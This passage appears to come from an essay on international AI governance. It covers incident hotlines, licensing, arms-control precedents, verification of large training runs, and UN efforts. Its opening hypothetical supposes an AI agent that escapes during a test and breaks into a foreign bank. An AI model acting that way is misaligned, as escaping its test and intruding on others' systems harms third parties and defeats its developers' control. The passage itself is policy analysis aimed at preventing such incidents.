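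The incident channel is more useful than its modest wording suggests. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes during a test and breaks into a Chinese bank. Chinese officials might reasonably take it for an attack by the American government. A quick call could explain what had happened and help the bank shut the agent out. But governments could set up a channel without promising to use it, and a company might not tell its own government in time. The World Health Organization's rules are stricter, requiring a state to report an event within 24 hours of judging that it might be an international health emergency. To meet a similar duty for AI, each government would have to make its developers report incidents to it first.

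Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, wants each country to act without waiting for any of this. Each would license AI companies, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, and bar from its market any company that can't meet basic safety requirements. Losing a large market would raise L without a Security Council vote, but only for developers that sell products.

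### The argument from past agreements

Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the OPCW, argue in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Robinson belongs to The Elders, a group of retired leaders that has wanted an international AI safety body since May 2023. In 2024 she warned that governments and international organisations were struggling to keep up with AI, and that countries' promises at a summit in Seoul were still voluntary (Robinson, in *Mary Robinson reaffirms The Elders' call for global governance of AI*).

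Üzümcü's experience deserves some weight because he led the OPCW while it oversaw the removal of Syria's declared chemical weapons during a civil war, which few people would have thought possible a year earlier. Past success shows that rivals can cooperate on dangerous technology, but not that they usually do. Coe and Vaynman began their research from the observation that arms control is exceedingly rare.

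Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, thinks an AI counterpart to the IAEA is unlikely. He told Lenta.ru (*Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили*, 2026) that calls for a comprehensive ban are politically understandable, but that verifying one is "practically impossible". His reasons are that the most advanced work may be secret and that AI has very many users, spreads quickly, often has both military and civilian uses, and can be built into many other systems. He adds that the Pentagon's attitude will matter a great deal.

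Most of these reasons count more against controlling how people use AI than against limiting the largest training runs, because an inspector who wants to know whether anyone has trained a model on 100,000 chips doesn't need to find its millions of users. Secrecy is an obstacle to both, because it also leads governments to keep inspectors out of data centres. Kozyulin says that verification is practically impossible, and Baker and colleagues say that most of the technology for it doesn't exist yet. These views are closer than they sound, but they differ on whether research can make verification possible.

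### Starting small when the technology moves fast

Supporters of the smaller steps hope they will grow into stronger agreements, as the first agreement to protect the ozone layer did. The Vienna Convention of 1985 required little more than cooperation on research. Two years later, governments agreed in Montreal to halve their use of the main ozone-depleting chemicals, and in 1990 they agreed to phase them out. But chemical companies were developing substitutes they could sell instead, whereas an AI developer told to stop training frontier models would have nothing comparable to sell.

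Nuclear testing is a less encouraging case. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both superpowers, and by the following August they had set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. They could move quickly because neither had to let inspectors in. The treaty left out underground tests, largely because the two sides couldn't agree on inspections. It took governments another 33 years, until 1996, to finish a treaty banning all tests, and it still isn't in force.

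The UN has made a small start with its scientific panel and a two-day Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July. Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) describes AI as evolving faster than the rules meant to contain it. Fortune reported that OpenAI said in September it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" and was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. An automated researcher could choose its own research questions. If OpenAI and the UN both keep to their timetables, governments will agree on a framework in November 2027 and have about four months to put it into practice before OpenAI's target date.

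Companies often miss their targets, and a delay of a few years would help the smaller institutions. The same delay might not help an agreement between the United States and China, because China could use those years to close the gap in compute. In Gan's model, a country that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring that country takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

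Political will can also change faster than institutions grow. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as threats that led even rivals to cooperate quickly. Jane Vaynman argues in a recent book that uncertainty at home, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible (New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026)). An American president who rejects global regulation in 2026 may have a successor who wants it in 2029.

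Verification tools have to be developed in advance. Baker and colleagues want governments, companies and philanthropists to pay for research, pilot projects and deliberate attempts to defeat the tools. They say this will decide whether states that want verification find "a few nascent options or many tried-and-tested technologies". None of this work requires the United States and China to agree first. A small UN forum could become an inspectorate within months of a disaster if the sensors and secure computers already worked. Otherwise, it would have to begin with interviews, whistleblowers and any intelligence its members chose to share.
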